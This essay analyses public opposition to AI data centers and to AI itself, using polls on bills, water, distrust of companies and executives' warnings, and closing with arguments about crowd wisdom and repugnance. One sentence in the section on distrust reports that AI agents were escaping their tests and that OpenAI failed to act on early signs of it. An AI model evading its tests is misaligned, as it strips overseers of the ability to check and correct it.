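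Opposition to local data centers grew in 2026 while pessimism about AI did not, which suggests that people don't oppose data centers only because of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition rose from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent in June and July. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country was 42 percent in the first survey and 39 percent in the second, a difference that could be chance.

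Opposition to data centers could still have come from opposition to AI if more people had learned what data centers are for. This is plausible because Pew found that between January and August, the share of Americans who had heard a lot about data centers rose from 25 to 35 percent, and the share who had heard nothing fell from 25 to 12 percent.

We can estimate how much difference that made. In January, 63 percent of those who had heard a lot thought data centers were bad for the environment, as did 48 percent of those who had heard a little. If those percentages had stayed the same while awareness grew, the national figure in August would have been

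(0.35 × 63) + (0.53 × 48) ≈ 47 percent

Opposition to data centers rose from 39 percent in January to 54 percent in August. Greater awareness accounts for about 8 of the 15 points, assuming that people who had only just heard of data centers thought like those who already knew about them. The other 7 points came from people with the same level of awareness becoming more negative. A rise like this doesn't show that AI was the reason, and it could happen without anyone changing their mind about AI, since people may have heard more stories about data centers' water use.

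Annenberg's results by level of AI use also cast some doubt on the view that opposition to data centers is opposition to AI. Among people who never used AI, 54 percent expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. But the two groups opposed a local data center at similar rates, 64 percent and 60 percent.

We should expect only a small difference, though, if AI is one reason among several. Cremieux reports that in Milltown's survey, people who expected AI to harm the economy were 28 points more likely to oppose data centers. If the same link holds for Annenberg's question, a group where the share of people negative about AI is 25 points higher should show 0.25 × 28 = 7 points more opposition, which is close to the 4 points Annenberg found, given the margins of error. Annenberg's finding is therefore strong evidence against AI being the only cause, but not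 against it having a moderate effect. The Caltech survey did find a larger difference, with people who used AI often or moderately about 20 percent more supportive of data centers than others.

### Electric bills

In Ansolabehere's poll, 66 percent of Americans said they expect data centers to raise their electric bills. The evidence through 2024 mostly doesn't support this expectation. Kiran Garimella, who has studied data centers for about a year, finds no good evidence that they significantly raised electricity prices through 2024, and writes that they lowered prices in some places, citing two papers (*Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash*, 2026). In Virginia, which has the country's densest cluster of data centers, energy prices closely followed the national average from 2000 to 2023, according to HSToday's *Northern Virginia’s Data Center Alley Processes 70% of Global Internet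 Traffic*.

A large new customer can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on power lines and plants, and its customers use 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so it has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover that cost. Then a data center arrives and uses another 250 million. If the existing equipment can handle this, the utility spreads the same cost over more electricity and the price falls to 8 cents. But if the utility has to spend another $50 million a year on new equipment, and all its customers share the cost, the price rises to 12 cents.

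Companies have built data centers much faster since 2024, so new equipment is now a more likely expense. Bove cites a Bloomberg analysis that found wholesale electricity costs had more than doubled in areas with data centers. Wholesale power is only part of a household's bill, though, and in most of the country, storms and utilities' other investments have probably raised bills more than data centers have. States can also make data centers pay for the equipment they need, but this doesn't always work as promised. Fortune (2025) reports that the first filing under an Indiana law meant to make them pay 80 percent still left other customers paying nearly 40 percent.

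Virginia regulators estimated that a typical household would save about $5.52 a month, or 3.4 percent of its bill, if data centers and other very large customers paid more of the cost of the grid, according to The Blaze's *What’s really behind the opposition to data centers* (2026). So the complaint about bills has some basis, at least in Virginia, but the amount seems too small to explain this much anger. People who expect a large increase may be thinking of future bills, and data that stop in 2024 can't show that they are wrong.

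### Water, noise and taxes

Water is the complaint with the weakest support nationally. Respondents to the Caltech survey were told that a Microsoft data center in Iowa used 11.5 million gallons in July 2022, about as much as seven golf courses. That would supply roughly 1,200 homes using 300 gallons a day each. The same data center used as much electricity as 100,000 homes, so its neighbors had far more reason to worry about power than about water. That much water use could still be a serious problem in a desert. In Tucson, Amazon withdrew from a project after residents objected to its cooling systems.

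The evidence on noise comes mostly from neighbors and the industry's critics. The Roosevelt Institute's *AI's Physical Footprint* describes constant low-frequency noise that disrupts people's lives, and the AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* warns of headaches, stress and lost sleep. A man with decades of experience in energy disputes told Fortune about children sleeping in basements with headphones on. These accounts are believable, but they don't show how many homes are affected. AI Now also criticizes pollution from gas turbines at a Memphis data center owned by Elon Musk's xAI. Noise and exhaust can give neighbors good reason to object, but they can't directly affect most of the people who answer national polls.

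The financial benefits depend on the deal a town makes. Cremieux writes that data centers pay high taxes, and Clark and Halsey note that some counties welcome them because property tax revenue is falling. But Data & Society's *Myths of AI Data Centers Aren't the Future of American Prosperity* (2026) argues that the economic benefits are largely short-term and often fail to revitalize a community. Both can be true, since construction employs many people for only a few years, and a county that offers a large tax break gives up part of the revenue. Garimella writes that a finished campus the size of a shopping mall might employ only a few hundred people. In Pew's August survey, 22 percent of respondents thought data centers were good for local tax revenue, 21 percent thought they were bad for it and 32 percent didn't know.

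### Whether corrections change minds

If people oppose data centers because of false beliefs about water, correcting those beliefs should reduce the opposition. The Caltech survey came close to testing this. Every respondent read how much water and electricity the Iowa data center used. A random third also read the comparison with golf courses and swimming pools, and another third read that the electricity would supply 100,000 homes or a new aluminum smelter. More than 60 percent of each group opposed a local data center, and the comparisons made little difference.

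That is weak evidence about corrections, because no respondent was told that a belief was false. Some of the comparisons could also have alarmed people. Someone who didn't know how much energy 110 gigawatt-hours is might well worry more after learning that it could power 100,000 homes.

Mowshowitz credits Cremieux with showing that arguments about the harms and benefits of data centers raise support for them by only a few points, and infers that those harms were never people's true objection. But Cremieux concludes that people really are worried about water and prices, as they say they are, and that they are mistaken.

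The residents Jasmine Sun met did not believe the developers, so the developers' failure to persuade them doesn't show whether their stated objections are their real ones. A woman who thinks the company is lying about its cooling system will keep worrying about her well, and her worry may be sincere. To find out whether water is her real objection, someone would have to convince her that her well is safe and then ask her about the data center again.

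Offering people better terms seems somewhat more effective than making arguments. Cremieux reports that people are more supportive of data centers that have their own power supply, and that protections on costs and resources matter to 65 to 85 percent of people, depending on the poll. This suggests the practical complaints are at least partly sincere. But Austin told Radio IQ that water-efficient cooling and less noise probably wouldn't overcome the opposition. Direct payments to residents worked best in her research, but even they did not raise support to an average level.

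In June, UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed more than 3,200 adults, most of whom did not support a local data center. It asked the non-supporters what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22 percent said they would need more than $1 million.

The extra $5.52 a month that Virginia's regulators identified comes to about $66 a year, so $10,000 would cover it for about 150 years. People may have expected much larger increases, wanted compensation for something besides their bills, or been bargaining, since they lose nothing by asking for more in a survey. Still, most of them named a price, which is hard to reconcile with a principled refusal to let AI go ahead. The 22 percent who would accept only a fortune are more likely to be refusing on principle, although some may just love their town as it is.

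### How much each explanation can account for

The comparisons give a rough idea of how much opposition disappears when one thing changes.

| What changes | Opposition before | Opposition after | Share that disappears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The question doesn't mention AI (Cremieux) | 72% | 65% | 9% |
| The data center serves banking and video instead of training AI (ITIF) | 33% | 24% | 27% |
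| AI safety rules come with it (AI Policy Institute) | 57% | 38% | 33% |
| It could be anywhere in the country instead of near home (Cremieux) | 73.5% | 51% | 31% |
| The building is a warehouse (ITIF) | 46% | 23% | 50% |

The first three rows all concern AI and suggest that it accounts for between a tenth and a third of the opposition. The lowest figure is probably an underestimate, because people think of AI even without a reminder. The highest probably overstates AI's share, because "no rules" sounds bad in any context. These shares can't be added together, since a warehouse differs from a data center in several ways, including having no AI in it.

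AI may matter more than this, because someone who dislikes AI may also see less point in the building and object more to the noise. But in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 61 percent opposed a local data center and only 39 percent expected AI to be bad for the country. So at least 22 percent of respondents, more than a third of the opponents, opposed a data center without expecting AI to be bad for the country, although some of them may still fear what AI will do to their own jobs. Many of the opponents who did expect AI to be bad for the country would presumably have opposed a noisy building with few jobs anyway.

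The largest part of the opposition seems to come from people who expect a data center to use their town's electricity and water and bring little in return, while others get most of the benefit. They are often wrong about the water and may be wrong about how much it adds to their bills, but they are right that a finished data center employs few people for its size. These objections would apply equally to a data center that stored bank records, although far fewer people would be arguing about data centers if AI companies weren't building so many.

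## How much of the resistance comes from distrust or from the industry's own warnings?

Americans' distrust of AI companies probably explains more of their resistance to AI than the industry's own warnings do. The distrust is widespread and older than ChatGPT. The most widely read warning came in September 2026, when most Americans already opposed data centers near them. But distrust is not a very good predictor of who dislikes AI. Distrust may also be partly a judgment about AI's risks, since the danger depends on how its makers behave.

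### AI as a project of the elite

In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail into the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and two other people later shot at his door. In Indiana, a councilman who had approved a data center woke to 13 gunshots and found a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS" on his doorstep. Jasmine Sun (2026), in *AI populism's warning shots*, connects such attacks with AI populism, her term for a wider outlook that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted". AI populists think out-of-touch billionaires are pushing AI onto the public to lay off workers and watch everyone more closely. They object to the kind of society AI is bringing about, so they don't much care whether ChatGPT is useful to them or driverless taxis are safer.

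If Sun is right, teaching people more about AI would change few minds. She writes that caring a lot about AI no longer goes together with knowing a lot about it. She expects that most people who argue about AI from now on will be interested mainly in how it affects their existing beliefs and political aims.

Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labor, doubts that most people hold any such worldview. He wrote his reply, *AI as the new avatar of American capitalism* (2026), after graduating students booed a speaker for praising AI. In a passage quoted in *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* (precariatmusings, 2026), he argues that people see AI as an extension of an already unequal economy and expect it to make that economy more unequal. He thinks "AI populism" is just populism. The students had reason to be gloomy, whether or not AI was to blame. According to *A Seat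 on the Rocket Ship*, the education company Cengage found that 30 percent of the previous year's graduates had landed full-time work, down from 41 percent the year before.

If AI companies gave every household a share of their profits, Merchant would expect a graduate who is angry about her prospects to be more likely to accept the money and stop objecting, while Sun would expect a committed AI populist to still resent billionaires making the decisions. But Sun recommends a "grand bargain" that redistributes the gains, so she must think that many opponents would take one. Merchant's description seems likelier to fit most people, since someone can tell a pollster that AI will do more harm than good without the kind of worldview that shooting at a councilman's house may require.

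Many people complain about who will profit from AI. Fortune (2026) reports that in a Milltown Partners survey of 6,872 registered voters, 59 percent objected that the gains will go mainly to corporations, though 67 percent pointed to rising energy bills. Blue Rose Research showed people pairs of concerns about data centers and asked which was worse. They chose higher utility costs 64 percent of the time and the complaint that data centers benefit technology companies more than the community 53 percent of the time.

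Sun also cites the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, who argues that people's attitudes to a technology depend on what it does to their incomes. Hand-loom weavers resisted the power loom because it replaced them, whereas the telescope put few people out of work. On this view, a worker who expects to lose her job to AI will oppose it even if its makers are honest. Fear of job loss probably explains some of the opposition, but most employed Americans aren't worried about losing their own jobs to AI.

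### What people distrust

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in an August 2026 statement quoted by Willison (2026). He says ordinary people don't trust companies, governments or the technology industry, and always suspect them of finding some new way to cheat the public. He thinks the causes go back decades. Amodei was answering critics who blame him and other AI leaders for frightening people, so he has a motive to prefer this explanation. But he also accepts the criticism that AI companies, including his own, haven't yet delivered the benefits they promised.

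Polls show that few Americans trust companies on AI. Semafor reports that in a Gallup and Bentley University poll, 27 percent said they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Blue Rose asked whether people trust technology companies "to do the right thing" when developing AI and got the same figure. In Quinnipiac's polling, 76 percent said companies are not transparent enough about AI.

Some questions that seem to be about trust are harder to interpret. Blue Rose found that 64 percent of Americans think the country is rigged for the elite, but the only other choices were that it is mostly fair or that they weren't sure. Someone who thinks it is somewhat unfair had no choice that matched their view. Another 69 percent agreed that a small group of private technology companies should not be left alone to make decisions about AI. Someone could agree without distrusting any company, just as most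 people who trust an airline still want the government to inspect its planes.

The distrust also seems narrower than Amodei suggests. When Blue Rose asked whom people trusted more to protect communities from the effects of data centers, they picked agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency 72 percent of the time, their governor 66 percent, oil and gas companies 49 percent and Big Tech 26 percent. These results suggest that people distinguish between institutions, though as comparisons they don't show how much anyone trusts the Environmental Protection Agency.

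People like some of the companies that build AI and data centers. In Blue Rose's December 2025 survey, 78 percent had a favorable opinion of Google and 76 percent of Amazon. More people had an unfavorable opinion of OpenAI (36 percent) than a favorable one (29 percent). Perhaps people like Google for its search engine and maps but would not want it to decide how AI develops.

Distrust of technology companies is fairly recent. Krugman cites a 2015 Pew survey in which 71 percent of Americans thought those companies had a positive effect on the country and 17 percent a negative one. He says that goodwill had gone by 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. He attributes the change partly to the harm done by social media, but largely to "enshittification", the tendency of technology products to get worse for their users. The dates support Amodei's claim that distrust came before the backlash against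 AI, although by years rather than decades.

Distrust of elites might also explain why Americans are more hostile to AI than people elsewhere. precariatmusings argues that the Chinese are more cheerful about AI, despite high youth unemployment, because living standards in China have soared since 1979 and people expect their leaders to share the gains. In English-speaking countries, people remember factory closures, stagnant wages and unaffordable housing. The *New York Times* columnist Michelle Goldberg adds that Americans know their government is too slow to handle AI. But after decades of rapid growth, people in China might expect any new technology to make them richer, whatever they think of their leaders. They may also be reluctant to criticize a technology that an authoritarian government promotes.

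### Does distrust predict dislike of AI?

If people disliked AI mainly because they think the country is rigged, those who think so would dislike it much more than those who don't. Blue Rose's results for supporters of Kamala Harris and Donald Trump are a rough test of this.

| Blue Rose Research's surveys, December 2025 to March 2026 | Harris supporters | Trump supporters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| America is rigged for the elite | 88% | 41% |
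| A few technology companies shouldn't decide alone about AI | 72% | 68% |
| Picked Big Tech as the one they trust more on data centers | 26% | 27% |
| AI's effect on the number of U.S. jobs (good minus bad) | −53 | −45 |
| AI's effect on their data privacy (good minus bad) | −52 | −49 |
| Oppose building AI data centers close to where people live | 58% | 50% |

The two groups differ by 47 points on whether America is rigged, but by no more than 8 points on jobs, privacy or data centers. A general sense of unfairness therefore can't be the main reason for these opinions, unless Trump supporters have some other reason of about the same strength. Distrust of the technology companies in particular fits the table better, because both groups distrust Big Tech about equally and both think poorly of AI's effects.

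In Pew's 2024 surveys, experts trusted AI companies about as little as the public did but were much more hopeful about the technology, so people can distrust the companies and still expect good things from AI. The experts presumably expected benefits large enough to make up for the companies' conduct. Distrust may hurt AI's reputation more among people who don't expect to gain much from the technology.

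Comparing whole groups can't separate distrust from everything else that differs between them. A better study would ask each person about their trust in AI companies, fear for their job, moral objections to AI and knowledge of it, then use a regression to estimate how well each factor predicts their opinion of AI with the others held constant. If, among people with the same job fears, objections and knowledge, those who trust the companies were 20 points more favorable to AI, that would be good evidence that trust matters. It still wouldn't prove that distrust came first, because someone who dislikes AI's effect on her daughter's homework may come to distrust the companies that sell AI.

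Such a study should include moral objections, because some people would object to AI even if the companies were honest. Willison describes Chad Whitacre, a software developer who left the industry in May 2026 and called AI the last straw. Whitacre had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for more than 12 hours a day for three days. He found it intoxicating and then disturbing, as if another "person" were sharing his inner monologue. He now wants to live roughly as people did in 1980. His decision is hard to attribute to ignorance, and he doesn't seem to have feared for his job. Distrust may have contributed, since he also complained that the "person" in his head belonged to "a budding megacorp".

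Willison also recommends an essay by the technology journalist Nilay Patel, who thinks people dislike AI because it flattens them. Patel argues that the industry treats life as a set of processes to automate, while most people have never wanted to automate even the lights in their homes.

Blue Rose's tests of campaign messages suggest that this sort of objection may move people more than anger at the rich. The firm measured how much each message raised support for a Democratic candidate for governor:

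| Message | Gain in support | Rank among messages tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, not machines, should make important decisions about health care, jobs and legal rights | 1.9 points | 95th percentile |
| Protect families from AI scams, fake voices and deepfakes | 1.7 points | 92nd percentile |
| Machines should not steal or replace human creativity | 1.3 points | 69th percentile |
| Stand up to Trump and Big Tech billionaires over data centers | 0.6 points | 30th percentile |
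| Stand up to Big Tech over data centers that shift costs onto communities | 0.6 points | 28th percentile |

If anger at elites were the main source of the resistance, we would expect the last two messages to do better. But the test is imperfect, because the message about billionaires also attacks a president whom many voters support, and both of the weaker messages are about data centers rather than AI's other effects. A voter could also agree with what the message says about billionaires and still not change her vote.

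### Whether the warnings caused the fear

Krugman's first explanation for the backlash is that AI's makers told people to fear it. In 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20 percent within one to five years. Krugman considers such predictions a sales pitch and thinks the companies realized only later that they had scared the public too. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, has similarly criticized companies that announce the end of white-collar work and then ask for all the power to build data centers. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* cites a May 2023 statement, signed by Altman, Amodei and hundreds of others, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

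Krugman may be wrong that executives exaggerate the danger to raise money. Sun wrote in the *New York Times* that her industry sources were optimistic about jobs on the record but much grimmer in private, according to *A Seat on the Rocket Ship*. She told the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours that when she asked researchers at leading AI companies what an ordinary 17-year-old should do to prepare for the future, most said they had no idea. People who exaggerate a danger to raise money should be gloomier in public than in private, the opposite of what Sun found. But she mostly describes researchers, not the executives Krugman accuses. Even if the warnings are sincere, they can frighten people as much as cynical ones.

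The larger problem for Krugman's explanation is that the public may not have heard the warnings. Mowshowitz doubts that many people listen to AI executives. Amodei made his prediction about jobs in 2025. That December, 79 percent of Americans told Blue Rose that they hadn't heard enough about Anthropic to have an opinion of it, and 35 percent said the same of OpenAI.

However, people can remember a warning after forgetting who gave it. Sun points out that one of Senator Bernie Sanders's viral videos about AI consists largely of clips of executives talking. A viewer might remember only the claim that AI will take half of all office jobs.

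Still, the warnings would have needed a very strong effect to explain much of the change in opinion. Gallup's share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose by 8 points between 2025 and 2026. Suppose three in ten adults had heard the executives' warnings, and that the warnings caused the whole rise. They would have had to change the minds of 8 ÷ 0.30, or about 27, of every 100 people who heard them. For comparison, the best message in Blue Rose's test gained less than 2 points among people who had just read it. (Opinions about AI may be easier to change than votes, and people can hear a warning many times.)

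Experiments support the first step of Krugman's argument, that alarming messages alarm the people who read them. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, who read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more to begin with. The experiments can't show how many Americans encounter alarming messages in ordinary life, or whether the effect lasts.

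The timing only partly fits Krugman's argument. After the extinction statement of 2023, the share of Gallup respondents who said AI does more harm than good fell for two years. It rose again in the year after Amodei's prediction about jobs, as Krugman would expect, but much else happened that year, including a lot of data center construction.

There is also some tension between blaming distrust and blaming the warnings, because people who think AI executives are liars would seem to have little reason to believe them about the end of office work. They may believe a seller who criticizes his own product but doubt him when he praises it. Amodei himself says most people find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive. If people do judge executives this way, the companies can easily frighten the public but can't easily reassure it, and both explanations could be right. An experiment could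 test this by giving people the same warning, and the same reassurance, from an AI executive and from an independent scientist.

### The warnings of September 2026

In early September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for four months, warned publicly that AI could end humanity. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the warning drew 142 million views on X alone. That count can include several views by the same person, and many X users aren't American, but few warnings about AI can have spread so widely.

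Coxon's warning can't have caused the opposition that came before it. Change Research surveys collected in The Algorithmic Bridge's *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (2026) found that support for building data centers locally fell from 51 percent in March 2025 to about 25 percent in April 2026. Axios reports that AI companies were already worried about how much people disliked their product before anyone at Anthropic went public with the latest warnings.

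The existing dislike may explain why so many people paid attention. Fortune (2026) contrasts the reaction to Coxon with the weaker response when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, quit his job in May 2023. ChatGPT had been out for only five months, and people were mostly astonished by AI. Hinton was far more distinguished than Coxon, so the reaction probably differed because the audience had changed. If so, the 142 million views were partly a result of the backlash that Krugman's argument is supposed to explain.

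Polls that repeated a question also show little effect of the warnings on people's overall opinion. In September, Quinnipiac's respondents were about as likely as in March to expect more harm than good from AI. But something else could have improved opinion over those six months while the warnings made it worse. The question was also about daily life, and people could become much more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to do more harm in their daily lives. A poll with the same question about extinction just before and just after Coxon's warning would be a better test.

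In YouGov's polling, fear of human extinction from AI has grown since 2023 among liberals but not among conservatives. Both groups could have heard the same warnings from the industry, so any effect they had must have depended on people's politics.

### Distrust as a judgment about risk

People who attribute the resistance to distrust often assume that it has little to do with the technology itself. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, likewise distinguish faults in AI from faults in the economy around it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus blames both in *The growing AI backlash*, where he argues that generative AI has done more harm than good outside programming and a few other areas, partly because the systems are unreliable and nobody regulates them properly.

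Many of AI's dangers, though, combine the two kinds of fault. An unreliable system harms the public only if a company releases it, and that depends on how the company behaves when its rivals are close to catching up.

Suppose one new AI system in ten has a dangerous fault that shows up in testing. A careful company releases 5 percent of its faulty systems because it misjudges how serious the fault is. A company that fears losing to its rivals releases 60 percent of them. For each new system, the chance that the company releases it with a dangerous fault is

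- careful company: 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5 percent
- racing company: 0.10 × 0.60 = 6 percent

Someone who knows nothing about AI but correctly judges that they are dealing with the second kind of company has learned that the risk is 12 times as high as with the first. Their distrust is then part of a sensible estimate of the danger.

Sun's interviews give some reason to think that competition affects companies this way. She told 80,000 Hours that most people she knows in the industry expect AI to displace huge numbers of workers within a few years, and that it isn't unusual for researchers at the leading companies to think there is about a 10 percent chance that AI kills everybody. Many keep building it because they hope it will end disease and make everyone rich, but many also think that other companies would carry on if their own dropped out. A few influential people told her they didn't much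 mind whether humans stay in control. Sun talks only to people who are willing to talk to her, so she can't say how common each attitude is. Still, residents who suspect that the people behind AI would go ahead despite grave doubts are right about some of them. OpenAI's failure to act on early signs that its agents were escaping their tests also supports the suspicion.

This reply shows that distrust and technical concern can go together. Evidence that someone opposes AI because she distrusts its makers isn't evidence that she ignores the danger. But she can't judge from distrust alone how large the danger is. If only one system in 10,000 had a dangerous fault, the racing company would still be 12 times as risky as the careful one, and its risk would be only 0.006 percent. To know which figure is closer to the truth, she would need to know how often AI systems have such faults, which she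 can't learn from the companies' character.

Distrust should rest on relevant evidence. A company that made its search engine worse to sell more advertising has shown that it will put profit ahead of its users, which is some evidence about what it would do with a worrying test result. The size of its founder's fortune is much weaker evidence. Distrust can also lead people into mistakes. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centers help pay for schools and keep property taxes down, yet The Algorithmic Bridge cites a poll in which 51 percent of voters there thought data centers were making their tax bills worse.

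People who distrust AI companies don't seem to distinguish well between them. Sun finds that many people group OpenAI and Anthropic under "Big Tech", and that most Americans couldn't rate Anthropic. Treating the companies alike is fair if competition forces them all to take the same risks. But if some are much more careful than others, the careful ones gain little public trust for the money and time they spend on safety.

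Amodei says the way to win back trust is to actually cure cancer, but that could make matters worse in this respect. A company that did so would deserve enormous gratitude, and many people would probably stop worrying about its next AI system, even though the cure wouldn't make that system any safer.

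## When is an untrained hunch evidence about a technology?

A public hunch that a technology is dangerous is evidence of danger only if people have such hunches more often about dangerous technologies than about safe ones. This holds whether or not they can explain the hunch.

### How much resistance can add

Suppose that 20 percent of new technologies do serious harm, and that the public resists 80 percent of the harmful ones and 60 percent of the harmless ones. (These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.) Out of 100 technologies, the public then resists 64, of which 16 are harmful and 48 are harmless. Learning that the public resists a technology therefore raises the chance that it is harmful from 20 percent to only 25 percent (16 out of 64), even though the public resists most of the harmful ones.

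The likelihood ratio is the rate of resistance to harmful technologies divided by the rate for harmless ones, here 80 ÷ 60, or about 1.3. We multiply the starting odds by this ratio. A 20 percent chance is odds of 1 to 4, and 1/4 × 4/3 = 1/3, which means odds of 1 to 3, or 25 percent. Other invented rates give quite different answers:

| Harmful technologies resisted | Harmless technologies resisted | Likelihood ratio | Chance of harm if people resist | Chance of harm if they don't |
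| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 25% | 11% |
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 50% | 6% |
| 30% | 10% | 3 | 43% | 16% |
| 60% | 60% | 1 | 20% | 20% |

A public that resists only 30 percent of harmful technologies misses most of them, but its resistance is still good evidence of harm if it seldom resists harmless ones. If the public instead resists 80 percent of harmful technologies and 60 percent of harmless ones, a lack of resistance is more informative than resistance, and nearly halves the chance that a technology is harmful.

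The American public may be only slightly more likely to oppose harmful infrastructure than harmless infrastructure, since people dislike transmission lines about as much as coal plants. But opposition to local data centers is unusually strong. If harmless projects rarely provoke opposition that strong, it is better evidence of harm than milder opposition would be.

### Why a large crowd may add little

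About seven in ten Americans oppose a data center near them, and under some conditions agreement among so many people is strong evidence that they are right. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about those conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), he assumed that each voter is more likely than not to be right, and that whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. On those assumptions, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and the majority of a very large group is almost certain to be right. If each person is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of three people is right 65 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98 percent of the time.

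A secret ballot isn't enough to make people independent in this sense. Two strangers may have watched the same news report, and if it was wrong, they will probably both be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists shared concepts, and even noise or heat in the room, among the common causes that make people err together.

Suppose everyone relies on the same news, which is sound in three cases out of four. Each person is right 60 percent of the time when the news is sound and 40 percent of the time when it misleads, so one person is right in 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55 percent of cases. A huge crowd is right nearly every time the news is sound and wrong nearly every time it misleads, so it is right in about 75 percent of cases, and adding more people would not improve that.

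People also copy one another, and *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001) describes how this produces a cascade. One woman worries about a hazard, a friend who trusts her adopts the worry, and a third person who would otherwise have dismissed it defers to the two of them. Others keep their doubts private to avoid disapproval. The tenth person to join adds hardly any evidence, because she would probably have joined whatever the facts were. If Mowshowitz is right about the bandwagon against data centers, its latest converts add little to the evidence from early opponents.

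Worries about AI don't all come from the same source. A graduate whose job applications go unanswered and a teacher who reads essays her students didn't write have had different experiences. When they agree that AI does harm, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two people who watched the same viral video. But they have seen different harms, so neither confirms what the other saw.

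Condorcet's theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether AI will reduce employment. There may be no correct answer to whether a town should prefer quiet to tax revenue. If there isn't, a large majority for quiet would show what people want, but it wouldn't be evidence about data centers.

### Repugnance as a guide

Judd Rosenblatt's source credited the opponents of data centers with a "pre-reasoning intuition". The best-known argument for trusting such intuitions comes from a debate about cloning. After the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, the physician and bioethicist Kass (1998) argued in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* for a ban on cloning humans. He admits that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But in crucial cases he considers revulsion "the emotional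 expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it."

His examples include father-daughter incest, eating human flesh, rape and murder. He doubts that anyone can give an argument fully adequate to the horror of these acts, but he doesn't think the lack of one makes anyone's horror suspect. He therefore puts the burden of proof on those who would dismiss widespread revulsion as timidity or superstition.

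Kass also gives reasons. Wilmut's team transferred 277 nuclei to get one live lamb, so an attempt with humans would be an unethical experiment on the child. A clone would also have to live with genes that another person had already lived with, and parents would be designing a child instead of accepting one. Someone could find these arguments convincing without trusting repugnance.

Kass denies that people recoil from cloning because it is strange or new. That is hard to check, because we can only learn over time whether people were reacting to novelty or to something worse. People have grown used to in vitro fertilization, for example. Kass thinks such practices have weakened people's resistance to cloning, but people would also have come to accept these practices if their early unease had only been about novelty.

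In *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies*, the philosopher Nussbaum (2004) points out that most of Kass's examples have a victim who did not or could not consent. We can see what is wrong with murder without consulting our disgust. She thinks mutilating a corpse might be the one exception, and there she would rather reflect and argue than assume that repugnance is wise.

Nussbaum mainly objects that disgust is unreliable. People have felt it towards Jews, mixed-race couples and disabled people in public places. Kass could defend all of those reactions, which would be monstrous, or admit that disgust sometimes misleads. He would then need a way to tell good disgust from bad, and Nussbaum finds none in his essay. She also criticises Lord Devlin, a British judge who had relied on disgust to argue for laws against homosexuality. She argues that people often feel no disgust at racism, sexism and greed,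 which do great damage to a society, because they are common and even popular. If she is right about both kinds of error, the likelihood ratio for disgust must be low.

Nussbaum also draws on experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin, which show that disgust is distinct from a sense of danger because it can remain after the danger is gone. People will eat a poisonous mushroom once the poison is removed, but they refuse a sterilized cockroach.

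This doesn't discredit all strong feeling about AI. In *Discussing Disgust*, an interview with Reason, Nussbaum accepts that anger at wrongdoing and fear for our safety belong in public debate, because they involve thoughts about harm that other people can examine. Most of what Americans tell pollsters about AI is fear of this kind, about jobs or hacking, and we can check it against the facts.

Some reactions to AI look more like disgust. In one of Rozin's experiments, people usually liked a smell when they believed it came from cheese and found it repellent when they believed it came from feces, though the substance was the same. A reader who enjoys a poem until she learns that a machine wrote it may be reacting similarly. She may have a good reason to want poems written by people, but her new dislike of the poem isn't evidence that it will hurt anyone.

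### Should policy follow experts instead?

Fear can also focus on the wrong risks. In the late 1980s, according to Sunstein, the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's ranking of environmental health risks with its own experts' ranking. The public's top concerns included radioactive waste, nuclear accidents and hazardous waste sites, none of which the experts rated "high." The experts gave that rating to indoor radon and indoor air pollution, which the public ranked lowest. Radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer, isn't sold by anyone and gets little political or television attention.

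Sunstein blames mental shortcuts for many such errors. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, so they overestimate deaths from tornadoes and homicide and underestimate deaths from strokes and diabetes. Many also think a substance is either safe or dangerous, whatever the dose, and that natural things are safer than manufactured ones. Vivid stories make these errors worse. Reason's *Fear Factor* (2011) describes an experiment by Sunstein and Richard Zeckhauser in which students would pay four times more to avoid a one-in-a-million risk after hearing an emotional account of cancer.

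He concludes that governments should usually follow the statistical evidence rather than public fear. In practice this means cost-benefit analysis, in which experts estimate how much harm a rule would prevent and compare that with its cost. He concedes that experts have biases too. Toxicologists who work for industry are far more optimistic about chemicals than those who work for governments or universities. But he thinks toxicologists differ much less from one another than they do from everyone else.

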